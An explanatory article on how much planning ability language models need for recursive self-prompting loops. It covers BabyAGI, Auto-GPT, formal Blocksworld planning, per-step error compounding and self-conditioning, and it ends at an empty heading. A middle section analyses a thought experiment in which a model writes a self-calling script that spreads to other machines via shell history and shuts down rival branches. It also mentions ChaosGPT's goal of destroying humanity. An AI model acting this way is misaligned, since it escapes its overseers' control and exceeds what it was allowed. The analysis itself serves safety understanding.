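# How much planning ability recursive self-prompting requires of language models

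## What recursive self-prompting is, and what counts as planning

Recursive self-prompting means running a language model repeatedly so that its outputs become, or help to write, its later prompts. In each run, or call, the model takes in a text, the prompt, and produces a finished output. One call doesn't start another by itself, so an ordinary program around the model, the scaffold, builds the next prompt, stores results, runs tools and determines when to stop. The names "self-prompting" and "auto-prompting" were in use by spring 2023, when The Decoder's *GPT-4 goes a little AGI with Auto-GPT* reported them as a new trend. Most of the software that people now call AI agents works this way.

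How much planning ability the model needs for such a loop to reach a distant goal depends on what counts as planning and how much of the planning something other than the model has already done.

### The loop

In the most literal form of recursive self-prompting, a prompt instructs the model to write the next version of that same prompt. Konwinski (2023) wrote a one-paragraph prompt telling the model that it was a recursive function written in English, with four variables: an index and three successive Fibonacci numbers (each the sum of the two before it). The prompt ended with an instruction to output the same paragraph with the variables advanced one step. A few lines of Python sent the paragraph to the model, then sent back the paragraph the model returned.

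It mostly worked, but in the sixteenth response the model wrote 2504 instead of 2584. At other times it skipped a number, or got one wrong and the next one right, which Konwinski took as a sign that it was reciting a memorized sequence. The model did no planning. Konwinski had settled every step beforehand, and the model only had to repeat the same small step.

Most loops carry a goal and a growing record instead of a self-copying paragraph. In outline:

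```
record = empty
repeat
    prompt = build_prompt(goal, record)
    output = call_model(prompt)
    result = act_on(output)      # run a command, save a file, or do nothing
    add output and result to record
until output is a final answer, or a limit is reached
```

`build_prompt` may paste in the whole record and leave the model to work out what comes next, or it may insert an instruction for step four that a programmer wrote in advance.

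### BabyAGI and Auto-GPT

Two programs from the end of March 2023 popularized recursive self-prompting, and they divided the work differently. Both are now mainly of historical interest.

Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, published *babyagi*, a script of 140 lines, as a pared-down version of an agent he had shared on March 28. The user supplies an objective and a first task. The script then makes three kinds of call in turn:

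- An execution call receives the objective and the task at the head of the list, and returns a result. The script stores the result in a database so that later calls can draw on it.
- A task-creation call receives the objective, the last task, its result and the current list, and returns new tasks.
- A prioritization call returns the list in a new order.

Suppose the objective is to choose a laptop for a student. The execution call might return a paragraph on what students need, the task-creation call might add "compare battery life" and "check prices", and the prioritization call might put prices first. The plan exists only as this list, which the scaffold makes the model rewrite after every task. Nakajima described the script as an infinite loop. The version in *BabyAGI*, a documentation page for the LangChain programming library, stops when the list is empty or the loop reaches a maximum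 number of rounds.

Such a loop needed a way to carry out tasks as well as plan them, because otherwise its record filled up with descriptions of work. In LangChain's simplest example, which gives the model no tools, BabyAGI lists tasks but produces no concrete results when it executes them. According to Kahn (2023), in *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*, Nakajima's first version did not act on its responses either.

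Auto-GPT, which Toran Bruce Richards released on March 30, 2023, combined planning and acting in a single model call. Weng's *LLM-powered Autonomous Agents* (2023) reproduces its system prompt, which lists the user's goals and twenty commands, including searching the web, writing a file and running a Python program. Each reply has to contain the model's thoughts, a short bulleted long-term plan, self-criticism, and one command for the scaffold to run. The command "start_agent" launches another model with a prompt written by the first, which is self-prompting in the strict sense. The command "task_complete" shuts the program down, so the model also has to judge when the goal has been reached. Weng noted that much of Auto-GPT's code parsed the model's replies, and that models of the time struggled to adjust a plan after an unexpected error, though some observers expected loops like these to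 lead to fully automated companies.

### How loops have changed

Developers train reasoning models to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In that chain, a model can propose, reject and reorder steps within a single call, work that BabyAGI spread over separate calls. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of agent designs, describes this as search moving partly into the model. Planning modules outside the model still exist, but more of the scaffold's job is now to keep state, control permissions and enforce safety rules.

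Developers also train models for the loop itself. The models of early 2023 had been trained to give good single replies, so their training had not covered the way the scaffold used them. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) surveys the newer approach, which treats the model as a policy (a rule for choosing the next action) and rewards it over whole sequences of decisions. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) announced a coding model built on this kind of training. It was the company's first model trained to keep working across several context windows (a context window is the most text a model can handle in one call).

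*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's coding agent runs. The scaffold assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools, a description of the working folder and the user's request. If the model outputs a tool call, such as a shell command, the scaffold runs it, appends the result to the old prompt and runs the model again. The turn ends when the model outputs a message without a tool call.

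The scaffold does not require a planning call, but it provides a tool named `update_plan` that the model can use to write and revise a plan. When the record grows too long, the scaffold replaces it with a shorter one. In an early version, the model wrote a summary to serve as the replacement, so its output became its next input almost as directly as in Konwinski's paragraph.

Some recent systems are also recursive in the programmer's sense. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) places the model in a programming session where its code can send a question to another model call or start a complete new loop for a subtask that needs several steps. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) formalizes the idea as a stack of frames. A call opens a new frame containing only the sub-question, the model reads only the active frame, and a return closes that frame and appends the answer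 to the one below. The scaffold keeps the stack, so the model doesn't have to. Konwinski had earlier tried to make a prompt carry its own stack to compute the factorial of 11, and the model added entries correctly but failed when it had to remove them.

### Planning, execution and knowledge

A loop can fail because its plan was bad or because a good plan was carried out badly. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish three abilities that people often confuse. Planning is deciding which steps to take and in what order. Execution is carrying out those steps. Knowledge is information about what kinds of steps there are and how to combine them.

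Sinha and colleagues give the example of an agent that books flights. Its plan might be to check each flight's times, baggage allowance and airline reviews, then apply any discounts, then choose by cost and travel time. To execute the plan, the agent looks up each item and combines it with what it has found so far. It also needs to know how to do each step, such as how a reward program changes a fare. If the agent books the wrong flight, it may have left out the baggage check, misread a price halfway down the list, or misunderstood the discount. Only leaving out the check is a failure of planning, but the booking alone doesn't show which error occurred. Sinha and colleagues argue that critics have mistaken failures of execution on long tasks for an inability to reason or plan.

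What counts as planning depends on how much a single step covers. "Apply any discounts" is one step in this plan, but an agent that has never seen the airline's website has to plan how to do it. A claim about planning ability therefore needs a stated level of detail, which formal planning problems specify.

### A planning problem, formally

Researchers in automated planning, a branch of AI much older than language models, have an exact definition of planning. *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022) tests language models on its simplest form, the classical planning problem.

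A state is a set of facts, such as "C is on A" or "the hand is empty". An action *a* has preconditions, pre(*a*), which are the facts that must hold before anyone can take it. It also has effects: the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). Taking *a* in state *s* produces a new state by the transition rule

γ(*s*, *a*) = (*s* − del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*).

A problem consists of the available actions, a starting state *I* and a set of goal facts *G*. Let *s*₀ = *I*, and let each later state *sᵢ* be γ(*sᵢ*₋₁, *aᵢ*). The sequence *a*₁, …, *aₙ* is a valid plan if pre(*aᵢ*) ⊆ *sᵢ*₋₁ for every *i* and *G* ⊆ *sₙ*. That is, each action is possible when its turn comes, and the goal holds at the end. Planning researchers usually write this in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which a program can read and check.

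The standard example is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and a hand that holds one block at a time. The hand can pick up a block from the table, put a block down on the table, unstack a block from another, or stack a block on another. The hand must be empty to pick up or unstack a block, and that block must have nothing on top of it. The hand can stack a block only on another block that has nothing on top of it.

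Take three blocks. C sits on A, and A and B stand on the table. The goal is to have A on B and B on C. This is a valid plan:

| Step | Action | Arrangement afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack C from A | A and B on the table, C in the hand |
| 2 | Put down C | A, B and C on the table |
| 3 | Pick up B | A and C on the table, B in the hand |
| 4 | Stack B on C | B on C, A on the table |
| 5 | Pick up A | B on C, A in the hand |
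| 6 | Stack A on B | A on B on C |

A sequence that begins with picking up A is not a plan, because C is on top of it. Picking up B and stacking it on C is possible and achieves half the goal, but it leaves A at the bottom of a tower of three. B then has to come off again before either of the other blocks can move. The best continuation reaches the goal after ten actions in total, when six would be enough.

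That ten-action sequence is still a valid plan, because a plan can be valid without being short. Tests often require only validity. In an example from PlanBench, GPT-4 solved a four-action problem in six actions by moving a block unnecessarily, and Valmeekam and colleagues counted the answer as a success. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, also accept any valid plan. They check each plan with a separate program, since a language model is not guaranteed to produce valid plans, or to find a plan when one exists.

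Any Blocksworld problem can also be solved by putting every block on the table and then building the goal from the bottom up. In the three-block problem, this method gives exactly the six actions above. Corrêa and colleagues found that Gemini 3.1 Pro often used it in its written reasoning. So a valid plan is good evidence that the model can produce valid plans for that kind of problem, but weaker evidence that it searched among alternatives. The difference between searching and following the method grows with the number of blocks, because three blocks can be arranged in 13 ways and ten blocks in nearly 59 million, while the method stays the same.

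Ordinary tasks rarely come in this form. Nobody has listed all the facts and actions involved in running a marketing campaign, for example, and an action there can have more than one outcome. The definition applies only loosely to such tasks. Each step has to be possible when the loop reaches it, and someone or something has to be able to tell whether the goal has been met at the end.

### Whole plans and single actions

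In Blocksworld nothing unexpected happens, so a planner can write out every action before touching a block. Where outcomes are uncertain, a loop can instead choose one action, check the result, and choose again. This is usually called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, gives the standard comparison. ReAct adapts to surprises but can be short-sighted and get stuck repeating the same steps. Planning first uses fewer resources, but an early failure can spoil the rest of the plan. Many systems combine the two by making a rough plan, then choosing actions one at a time within each part.

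In *As Expected?*, Zhu, Che and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off on three sets of simulated tasks: household chores in text (ALFWorld), school science experiments in text (ScienceWorld) and household chores in images (EB-Habitat). They had several models either choose one action per call or write up to five, which the scaffold ran without calling the model between them. Scores run from 0 to 100, and cost is the amount of text processed, weighted by price.

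| Task set | Score, one action per call | Score, up to five per call | Cost of the five-action version, relative to one per call |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 88.8 | 83.6 | 0.57 |
| ScienceWorld | 89.4 | 82.6 | 0.41 |
| EB-Habitat | 66.9 | 56.6 | 0.38 |

Having the model write several actions in advance cut the cost by around half but lowered scores by five to ten points. In one example from Zhu and colleagues, the model planned to put a glass cup in an oven and then switch the oven on. The oven was closed, so the cup never went in, but the scaffold switched the oven on anyway. When the scaffold instead stopped a batch of actions as soon as a result differed from the model's prediction, scores came back to within about a point of the version that wrote one action at a time. Most of the loss therefore came from acting without checking the results, rather than from thinking several actions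 ahead.

A loop that takes one action at a time may still involve a lot of planning. A reasoning model can work out all six Blocksworld actions in its chain of thought and output only "unstack C from A". The scaffold sets the number of actions per call, so that number doesn't measure how far ahead the model has looked.

### Three questions, and who supplies the plan

The question of how much planning recursive self-prompting requires has three parts: how much it takes to start a loop, to keep it going, and to make it reach a distant goal. Starting a loop means producing an output that can serve as a further prompt, which Konwinski's paragraph did without any planning. Keeping it going means that each call leaves something usable for the next and that the process neither breaks down nor stops early.

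A self-prompting loop can start, keep running, and take only actions that are possible at each step without ever reaching its goal. If the goal is to put block A on block B, for example, a loop that only picks up B and puts it down again will never achieve it. Only reaching the goal requires the whole sequence of actions to be a valid plan, though the model doesn't have to produce all of that plan.

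A programmer can supply the plan. Anthropic's *Building effective agents*, a guide for developers from December 2024, distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance fixes the path, from agents, in which the model directs the process. In a workflow, one model call might write an outline, a check might confirm that the outline meets certain criteria, and another call might write the document. The programmer chooses these steps and their order in advance, whereas in an agent the model chooses them as it goes. Some systems fall in between, such as those in which a central model divides up the task and hands the parts to other models.

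A tool can supply the plan as well. Weng describes a method called LLM+P in which the model translates a problem into a formal language called PDDL. A classical planner, which is a search program built for such problems, finds the plan, and the model translates it back into ordinary language. The model needs to describe the problem correctly, but it does none of the search. In *Long-Horizon Plan Execution in Large Tool Spaces through Entropy-Guided Branching* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the method follows a fixed written plan for an online-shop task, and the model has to pick the right tool for each step from a library of 1,000.

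The user can also supply part of the plan. "Put A on B and B on C" leaves all the planning to the model. "Clear everything onto the table first, then build from the bottom" leaves very little, and if the user gives a numbered list of six actions, the model only has to carry them out. The blocks end up in the same place each time, so the finished tower doesn't show how much the model planned unless you know which instruction it received.

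## How little planning it takes to start a loop

A person can start a self-prompting loop by writing the first prompt and the scaffold. A model can also start one by answering a question with a program that calls the model again. *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* (Veedrac, 2022) uses a thought experiment to argue that a model needs very little planning to do this. The post appeared on the AI safety forum LessWrong the year before Auto-GPT was released.

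### A short script for getting paperclips

Veedrac imagines a text predictor whose builder thinks it is safe because it isn't an agent. It has no goals of its own and no memory between calls. It can think ahead only within one forward pass, the single run through the network that produces the next piece of text. Veedrac estimates that this is equivalent to about ten seconds of coherent human thought. Apart from planning, the model is very strong, with better intuition than any person who has ever lived, so the argument doesn't cover models that are weak overall.

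The user asks for the best way to get a lot of paperclips by tomorrow, and the model suggests buying them online. The user asks for a better way. This time the model answers with a short shell script, a list of commands for the computer to run. In outline:

```
preface = "You are helping a script collect paperclips by tomorrow.
           To call the model again, use this command: ..."
ideas = call_model(preface + "List some ideas.")
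for each idea in ideas
    program = call_model(preface + "Write code for this idea: " + idea)
    run program
```

If the first call returns five ideas, the script makes six calls and runs five programs. The preface, which goes into every prompt, makes the loop recursive. A program written for one idea can use the same command to call the model again, and that call can produce another program that does the same. Without the preface, the script would probably make one round of calls and stop.

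According to Veedrac, the model only had to recognize that language models can write simple programs for ideas on a list, and to consider whether that was a good way to act on them. Spelled out, it had to know:

- that there was probably a language model to call, which the opening prompt suggested by describing the conversation as one with a language model;
- that such a model can list ideas and turn a short description into code;
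- how to write a shell loop that feeds one command's output into another;
- roughly what would happen if somebody ran the result.

Only the last of these involves looking ahead, and not very far. The model didn't choose between the ideas, put them in order or work out which programs would succeed. The script treats each idea separately, so it can try them in any order. By contrast, in the three-block problem described earlier, swapping any two neighboring actions makes the plan invalid.

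The script wouldn't work as written. It calls the model through a command with a made-up name, since the model has no access to details of how its owner runs it. Veedrac's full version also misspells the variable that holds the idea. A shell normally treats an unknown variable as empty text, so each later call would prompt the model to write code for a blank suggestion. These are errors of knowledge and execution, and a programmer could fix both in a minute without changing the plan.

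Somebody also has to run the script. In the story's main version, the user reads it, sees that it could send thousands of emails or place a dozen orders, and decides not to run it. A commenter replied that someone else would, and linked to a hobby project that connected GPT-3 to a computer's command line.

Some evidence that models could write code of this kind appeared the following year. Herd (2023) wrote in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape* that GPT-4 had produced all the code for BabyAGI and that the first version took about three days. But Nakajima had the idea for the loop, so this shows only that GPT-4 could write one on request, not that it would have proposed one when asked about paperclips.

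### What the rest of the story assumes

Veedrac then considers what would happen if the user ran the script. It might crash, because one bad assumption in a subprogram can make the whole list fail. It might place a lot of orders and make reasonable progress by trying many obvious things at once. In the most dramatic version, which requires much more of the model, the calls begin to coordinate and improve the system they belong to.

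| Step in the story | What a call has to do | Planning involved |
|---|---|---|
| List ideas | Recall ways of getting paperclips | Almost none |
| Write a program for one idea | Put a few commands in a workable order | A little, within one call |
| Tell later calls how much time is left | See that the calls are uncoordinated, and act for the benefit of calls that don't exist yet | Some, across calls |
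| Rebuild the parent program | Realize that the running parent can't be changed, and write a replacement that keeps the goal and adds the missing feature | A subgoal with conditions of its own |
| Spread to other machines | Find the access commands in the shell's history and allow for failures | Some, but mostly knowledge and execution |
| Shut down rival branches | Judge which branch is best organized, and save the others' programs before stopping them | Several steps whose order matters |

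From the third row on, the model has to choose an action in one call for its effect on later calls. The last row requires planning in the ordinary sense, because a branch has to save its rivals' programs before stopping them, or it loses the programs.

Veedrac's answer is that no single call has to think of all this. The system evolves around the model, through prompts that produce prompts, and only one branch has to survive. This replaces foresight with trial and error, which can work, but only if the system can recognize partial improvements, an ability the story takes for granted. Suppose the system needs five improvements, and each call has a one-in-ten chance of finding the next one. If the system can recognize and keep each improvement, it needs about 50 attempts on average. If it can't, it has to get all five right in a single run of five calls, and the chance of that is one in 100,000.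 In the story, a branch judges its progress by summarizing and criticizing its own record, so the model has to be good at judging progress even if it is poor at planning. Veedrac also concedes that many branches would duplicate one another without knowing it, which wastes much of the search.

Another commenter questioned the starting assumption that the model can't plan beyond one forward pass, since a model can write a plan into its output, read it back, and copy important details forward before they drop out of its context window. Veedrac replied that the model would also have to do this in practice, and that almost nothing in its training text would have encouraged it. This was a fair reply about a pure text predictor, but it doesn't apply to current models, which developers train to work in loops.

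### Choosing each action when it is needed

The main dispute in the comments was over whether planning and acting can be neatly separated. Veedrac had argued that improving the steps of a plan is a different skill from carrying the plan out, or from wanting somebody to carry it out. A commenter objected that people have to think while they execute plans as well as while they make them, so it is misleading to imagine an "agent" part that simply puts a complete plan into effect.

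Veedrac answered that nothing in the story works that way, and that the system generates its actions one at a time, on demand. Its power comes from its ability to produce a good next action given everything observed so far, which Veedrac considers quite different from being an agent that carries the actions out. The commenter then admitted to not having read the post very carefully, but still thought the objection applied to the distinction as Veedrac had stated it in the comments.

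The reply answers the objection as far as the story is concerned, but it doesn't show that the loop needs little planning, because a good next action may depend on actions much further ahead. Let *d*(*s*) be the smallest number of actions needed to get from state *s* to the goal. A loop that always takes an action lowering *d* by one will reach the goal by the shortest route without storing a plan. In the three-block problem, *d* starts at 6. Unstacking C lowers it to 5. Picking up B instead raises it to 7, and then stacking B on C raises it to 8, even though this achieves half of the goal. To tell these actions apart, the model has to know something about *d*, and working out *d* is a planning problem.

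Some tasks have a shortcut, such as first moving every block onto the table in Blocksworld. If the model has learned the shortcut, choosing actions one at a time is easy. Otherwise, choosing each action still requires planning.

### The theoretical floor

A model can contribute very little if somebody else supplies the rules. *Memory Augmented Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (Schuurmans, 2023) proved that Flan-U-PaLM 540B can run any algorithm, without retraining, when a scaffold gives it an external memory. On its own, a model that reads a limited amount of text and always gives the same output for the same input is a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of possible states. Adding external memory removes that limit.

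The proof uses a universal Turing machine. A Turing machine has a long tape of symbols, a head that reads one symbol at a time, and a current state. At each step, the machine looks up the state and the symbol in a table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine whose description is on its tape. According to the widely accepted Church–Turing thesis, Turing machines can carry out any step-by-step procedure, so a universal one can run any algorithm. Schuurmans chose a very small universal machine with 15 states and two symbols, 0 and 1.

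Each state becomes a prompt. The scaffold inserts the symbol under the head, calls the model, and reads from the output what to write, where to move and which prompt to use next. The first two prompts follow these rules:

| Prompt | Symbol read | Symbol written | Move | Next prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | Right | B |
| A | 1 | 1 | Right | A |
| B | 0 | 1 | Right | C |
| B | 1 | 1 | Right | A |

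Suppose the tape reads 1 0 0 and the head starts at the left with prompt A. The first call leaves the 1 unchanged, moves right and selects A again. The second leaves the 0 unchanged, moves right and selects B. The third changes the last 0 to 1, moves right and selects C. The tape now reads 1 0 1, and none of the three calls required information about the computation's purpose.

Fifteen states and two symbols make 30 cases, but one state does the same thing whichever symbol it reads, so there are 29 different prompts to check. Schuurmans ran all of them and got the right output each time. These are the only prompts that can come up, so a computation of any length will be correct as long as the model keeps giving the same outputs.

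Even this was hard for the models of the time. Some that Schuurmans tried failed, and he couldn't get reliable answers to instructions of the form "if this, then that, otherwise something else", so he had to rewrite them as a default result followed by a single "if". The models had difficulty following a local rule, even though the task required no planning.

#### A loop with no separate memory

The scaffold parsed the outputs and managed the memory, so it was arguably doing some of the computing. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024) removed both functions in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*. Their loop appends the model's output to a growing sequence, and the model reads two symbols of that sequence per call, moving forward one symbol each time. This is nearly pure recursive self-prompting. It also matches a Lag system, a model of computation from 1963 whose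 rules specify what to append after reading a given pair of symbols.

The sequence works as a circular queue, and the system computes by passing marks around it. A simple set of rules copies the first symbol of the pair to the end of the queue. The copy carries a mark only if the second symbol of the pair had one. Starting with a mark on c:

```
a  b  c* d      read a b,   append a
b  c* d  a      read b c*,  append b*
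c* d  a  b*     read c* d,  append c
d  a  b* c
```

After three calls the mark has moved one place to the left, from c to b. Moving it to the right takes far more calls, because each symbol is paired only with its right-hand neighbor, so information about a mark travels only leftward. To move the mark one place to the right, a signal has to circle the queue repeatedly while other marks record where it started. For a queue of *n* symbols, simulating one leftward move of the Turing machine takes 2*n* calls, and an ordinary rightward move takes *n*(*n* − 1)² + 3*n*. With 100 symbols, the leftward move takes 200 calls and the rightward move takes 980,400.

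For the same 15-state machine, the construction gives 2,027 rules over 262 symbols. Schuurmans and colleagues put the rules in a single system prompt and confirmed that Gemini 1.5 Pro applied every one correctly. All but 16 of the rules append one symbol. The other 16 append two, so the memory can grow, which the loop needs in order to run every algorithm.

A classical planner is an ordinary algorithm, so somebody could encode one in the starting sequence along with a Blocksworld problem. The loop would then find a valid plan, although no call would receive the goal or more than two symbols of the working memory. The model would only follow local rules, because the program contains the whole planning method. Schuurmans and colleagues show that even a 4-gram model, which chooses the next symbol by looking up the previous three in a table, can simulate any Turing machine in such a loop. A lookup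 table does no planning, so the model needs no planning ability if the right program is supplied.

That result is weak evidence about how well loops work in practice, because it assumes that the model never makes a mistake. In real loops, errors build up over many steps. It also assumes that somebody has already written the program, and writing it may be most of the work when the goal is open-ended. Veedrac's script gives the later calls a goal and a command for making more calls, but no method for reaching the goal, so the model has to work one out during those calls.

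### How far ahead one call looks

Veedrac's figure of ten seconds was a guess about an imaginary model, but researchers have since looked for planning inside real ones. Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) reported that a model writing rhyming verse picks the rhyme word in advance and then writes the line toward it. This is planning on a small scale. Veedrac's script needs similar foresight, because the model has to define the preface before using it and include the information later calls will need.

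Other evidence suggests that this foresight is weak at first. In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) asked two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to guess the heights of random British adults, one after another. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses, with each sequence starting from a different height. They then tested how well the model's internal activity at one point predicted the numbers it would write later. If the activity predicts a number that the model hasn't written yet, the model may already be planning it.

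The predictions became much worse as the gap between the comma and the predicted number grew, so the models seemed to look only a short way ahead. But the lookahead strengthened as the sequence went on. Yan and colleagues measured how well the activity at each comma predicted the third number after it. On a scale where 1 is a perfect fit, the score had risen to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen by late in the sequence.

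Yan and colleagues think this happens because a prompt written by a person differs from the text a model produces itself. At first the model is uncertain what sort of continuation is called for, so it relies on general tendencies from training. As its own output accumulates, the uncertainty shrinks and the plan becomes stable. However, the models always chose their most likely next output, which can produce a regular pattern. Such a pattern could also explain the result, because it would make later numbers easier to predict without any more planning.

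A second experiment tested the first steps more directly. Yan and colleagues showed the models 64 numbers drawn from a bell curve and asked them to continue the series. They then gave each model only the 64 numbers it had generated and asked it to continue again. When the true average was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the real samples and 9.4 after its own. This fits the explanation well, but the effect wasn't consistent. With a true average of −30, Llama did slightly worse after its own numbers, and for Qwen the difference was never statistically significant.

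Both experiments used small models and lists of numbers, and Yan and colleagues say the main thing left to test is free text. If the pattern holds there, a model's plans would become steadier as a loop fed it more and more of its own writing, but an overall plan written at the start would rely on the model's lookahead when it is weakest. A reasoning model's chain of thought gives it some protection against this.

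### What early loops added

In April 2023, within weeks of the release of BabyAGI and Auto-GPT, Herd predicted that loops would "dramatically enhance the effective intelligence" of the models inside them. He thought that breaking a problem into separate mental tasks and returning to one's own thoughts were central to human intelligence. A loop would give a language model these abilities, along with a memory of what it had done and something to direct its efforts. He had also found GPT-4 easier to use for multi-step planning than he had expected. He thought the internet would be full of programs that run such loops within a year.

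Herd called this a prediction. The existing programs, which people had built in days, were limited and prone to error. One of his examples was ChaosGPT, a copy of Auto-GPT that somebody had given the goal of destroying humanity. It started without difficulty and kept producing thoughts about its goal, but Herd judged it too stupid to get very far.

He returned to the forecast after the first reasoning models had come out, and wrote that progress had been a bit slower than he expected. One reason was that chain of thought had worked less well than he had assumed. People rarely write down all the steps of their reasoning, so ordinary training text contains too few examples to learn from, and models needed special training, as in OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, to get better at it. Another reason was that agents couldn't read web pages properly until they could process them as images, and developers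 lost time working around the failures. He also noted that people had been more enthusiastic about building better models than better agents.

Only the first of these concerns reasoning, which was central to the original forecast. Herd had expected the loop to supply the step-by-step thinking that a single call lacked. In his later account, developers had to train that ability into the model before loops could make much use of it. The trouble with web pages was in execution, and better planning would not have fixed it. Herd still expected agents built on language models to become very capable, and thought progress would speed up now that the large companies were turning to them.

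## Carrying out a plan that is already given

A loop can fail even when no planning is left to do. A model given a correct plan and all the information needed to follow it still has to carry out every step, and on a long task even a small chance of error per step makes failure likely. Konwinski's Fibonacci prompt, which went wrong at the sixteenth response, is a simple example.

### How errors add up

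Let *p* be the step accuracy, the probability that the model does a single step correctly. Sinha and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that *p* is the same at every step regardless of earlier errors, and that the model never corrects itself, so a single wrong step ruins the task. The probability of getting two steps right is then *p* × *p*, and for *t* steps it is *p*ᵗ.

The horizon length *H* is the number of steps at which this probability has fallen to a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*ᴴ = *s* and taking logarithms gives *H* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

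*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

| Step accuracy | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 90% success |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 1 |
| 99% | 69 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 105 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 1,054 |

When *p* is close to 1, *H* at 50% success is roughly 0.69 / (1 − *p*), so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer. Raising *p* from 99% to 99.9% looks like a tiny improvement on a test of single steps, but it extends the horizon from 69 steps to 693. Sinha and colleagues argue that short tests can therefore make progress look slower than it is.

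The same formula also supports a pessimistic argument, because *p*ᵗ falls toward zero for any fixed *p* below 1. Yann LeCun used similar assumptions in a 2023 slide entitled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (2026) states formally that a constant error rate cannot support tasks of unlimited length if errors are impossible to recover from. Whether this matters in practice depends on the length of the task, how small the error rate can get, and whether the two assumptions hold.

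### A task with no planning in it

To test execution alone, Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one or more of the words and had to look up their values and add them to a running total. The dictionary supplies the knowledge, and the words serve as the plan because they determine what to look up and when. In an example from the prompt, "alarm" is worth 88 and "coach" is worth −31, so the total after these two words is 57. The next two words, "doubt" and "cable", are worth −64 and −32, which brings the total to −39.

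In the first experiment, Sinha and colleagues tested four Qwen3 and three Gemma3 models, with 4 billion to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The models received one word per turn and had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest got the first step right almost every time, but the share of runs without a mistake fell below 50% within 15 turns for every model, including the best, Qwen3-32B.

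By the formula, a horizon of 15 steps corresponds to a step accuracy of about 95.5%, whereas a steady 99% would give a horizon of 69 steps. Part of the accuracy gap between the first step and the later ones comes from the task itself. The total starts at zero, so the model only has to copy a value from the dictionary in the first turn and starts adding in the second.

The models stayed nearly perfect over long runs when Sinha and colleagues asked only for a word's value or only for the sum of two numbers. Accuracy slowly declined when the models were given a number and had to add it to a running total, and it declined faster when they also had to look the number up. The difficulty was keeping the total correct while doing something else. Larger models lasted longer, even though the task required no extra knowledge or planning.

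### Self-conditioning

Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, for two likely reasons. The record grew longer, and models use long prompts less reliably. It also accumulated more of the model's own mistakes.

To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if the model had properly updated the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so an error carried over from an earlier turn didn't count against the new answer.

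With a completely correct history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which shows the effect of length. The drop was smaller for larger models, and three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) were nearly perfect. But even for these three, accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models to produce the most likely continuation of a text, since a series of wrong answers is likely to be followed by another.

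Self-conditioning, in which earlier errors make later ones more likely, can't explain why the models failed within 15 turns. Horizon length counts the steps up to the first error, and until then the record contains no errors to condition on. The effect matters afterwards, in loops that could still recover from an error.

The Qwen3 models didn't self-condition when they were allowed to think before answering. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have trained these models to aim for a correct result instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. The scaffold also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasoned afresh each turn without referring back to its previous answers. Step-by-step prompting without this reinforcement learning did not stop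 the Gemma3 models from self-conditioning.

A scaffold can also reduce the problem by keeping only the last few turns in the prompt. This helped Gemma3 12B, but it only suits tasks like the running total, where the model needs nothing from earlier turns.

The evidence that self-conditioning affects realistic tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues read failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and estimated that the agent kept repeating an earlier mistake in 48% of failures on ALFWorld's household chores, 33% on a simulated shopping site and 20% on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. However, whether a step in such a task was wrong is often a matter of judgment. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026), a position paper on long evaluations, treats the artificial histories as more direct evidence of a mechanism, but notes that a synthetic task can't settle what happens in real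 ones.

#### One wrong number, carried forward

An error can also have lasting effects without causing new errors. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed 400 short records one at a time, without thinking, and numbered each one. It never miscounted in 20 runs, a total of 8,000 steps. Adding one is evidently much easier than looking up a number and adding it to a total, which the same model could not do reliably for 15 turns.

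Serval then changed one count in the model's record so that it was ten too high. In all 20 runs, the count was still ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. The model added one correctly each time, so its step accuracy was perfect, but every count after the change was wrong. In a second set of runs, the scaffold put the true count at the top of each later message, and the model returned to it within two steps every time.

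The scaffold can also cause errors. When Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, the model lost count in all 20 runs. In a follow-up experiment with the same kind of disruption, it lost count in 15 of 20 runs without the reminder and in none with it. The scaffold can fix these problems by storing the state itself and keeping unnecessary text out of the prompt, neither of which requires the model to plan better.

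### How far a model gets in one call

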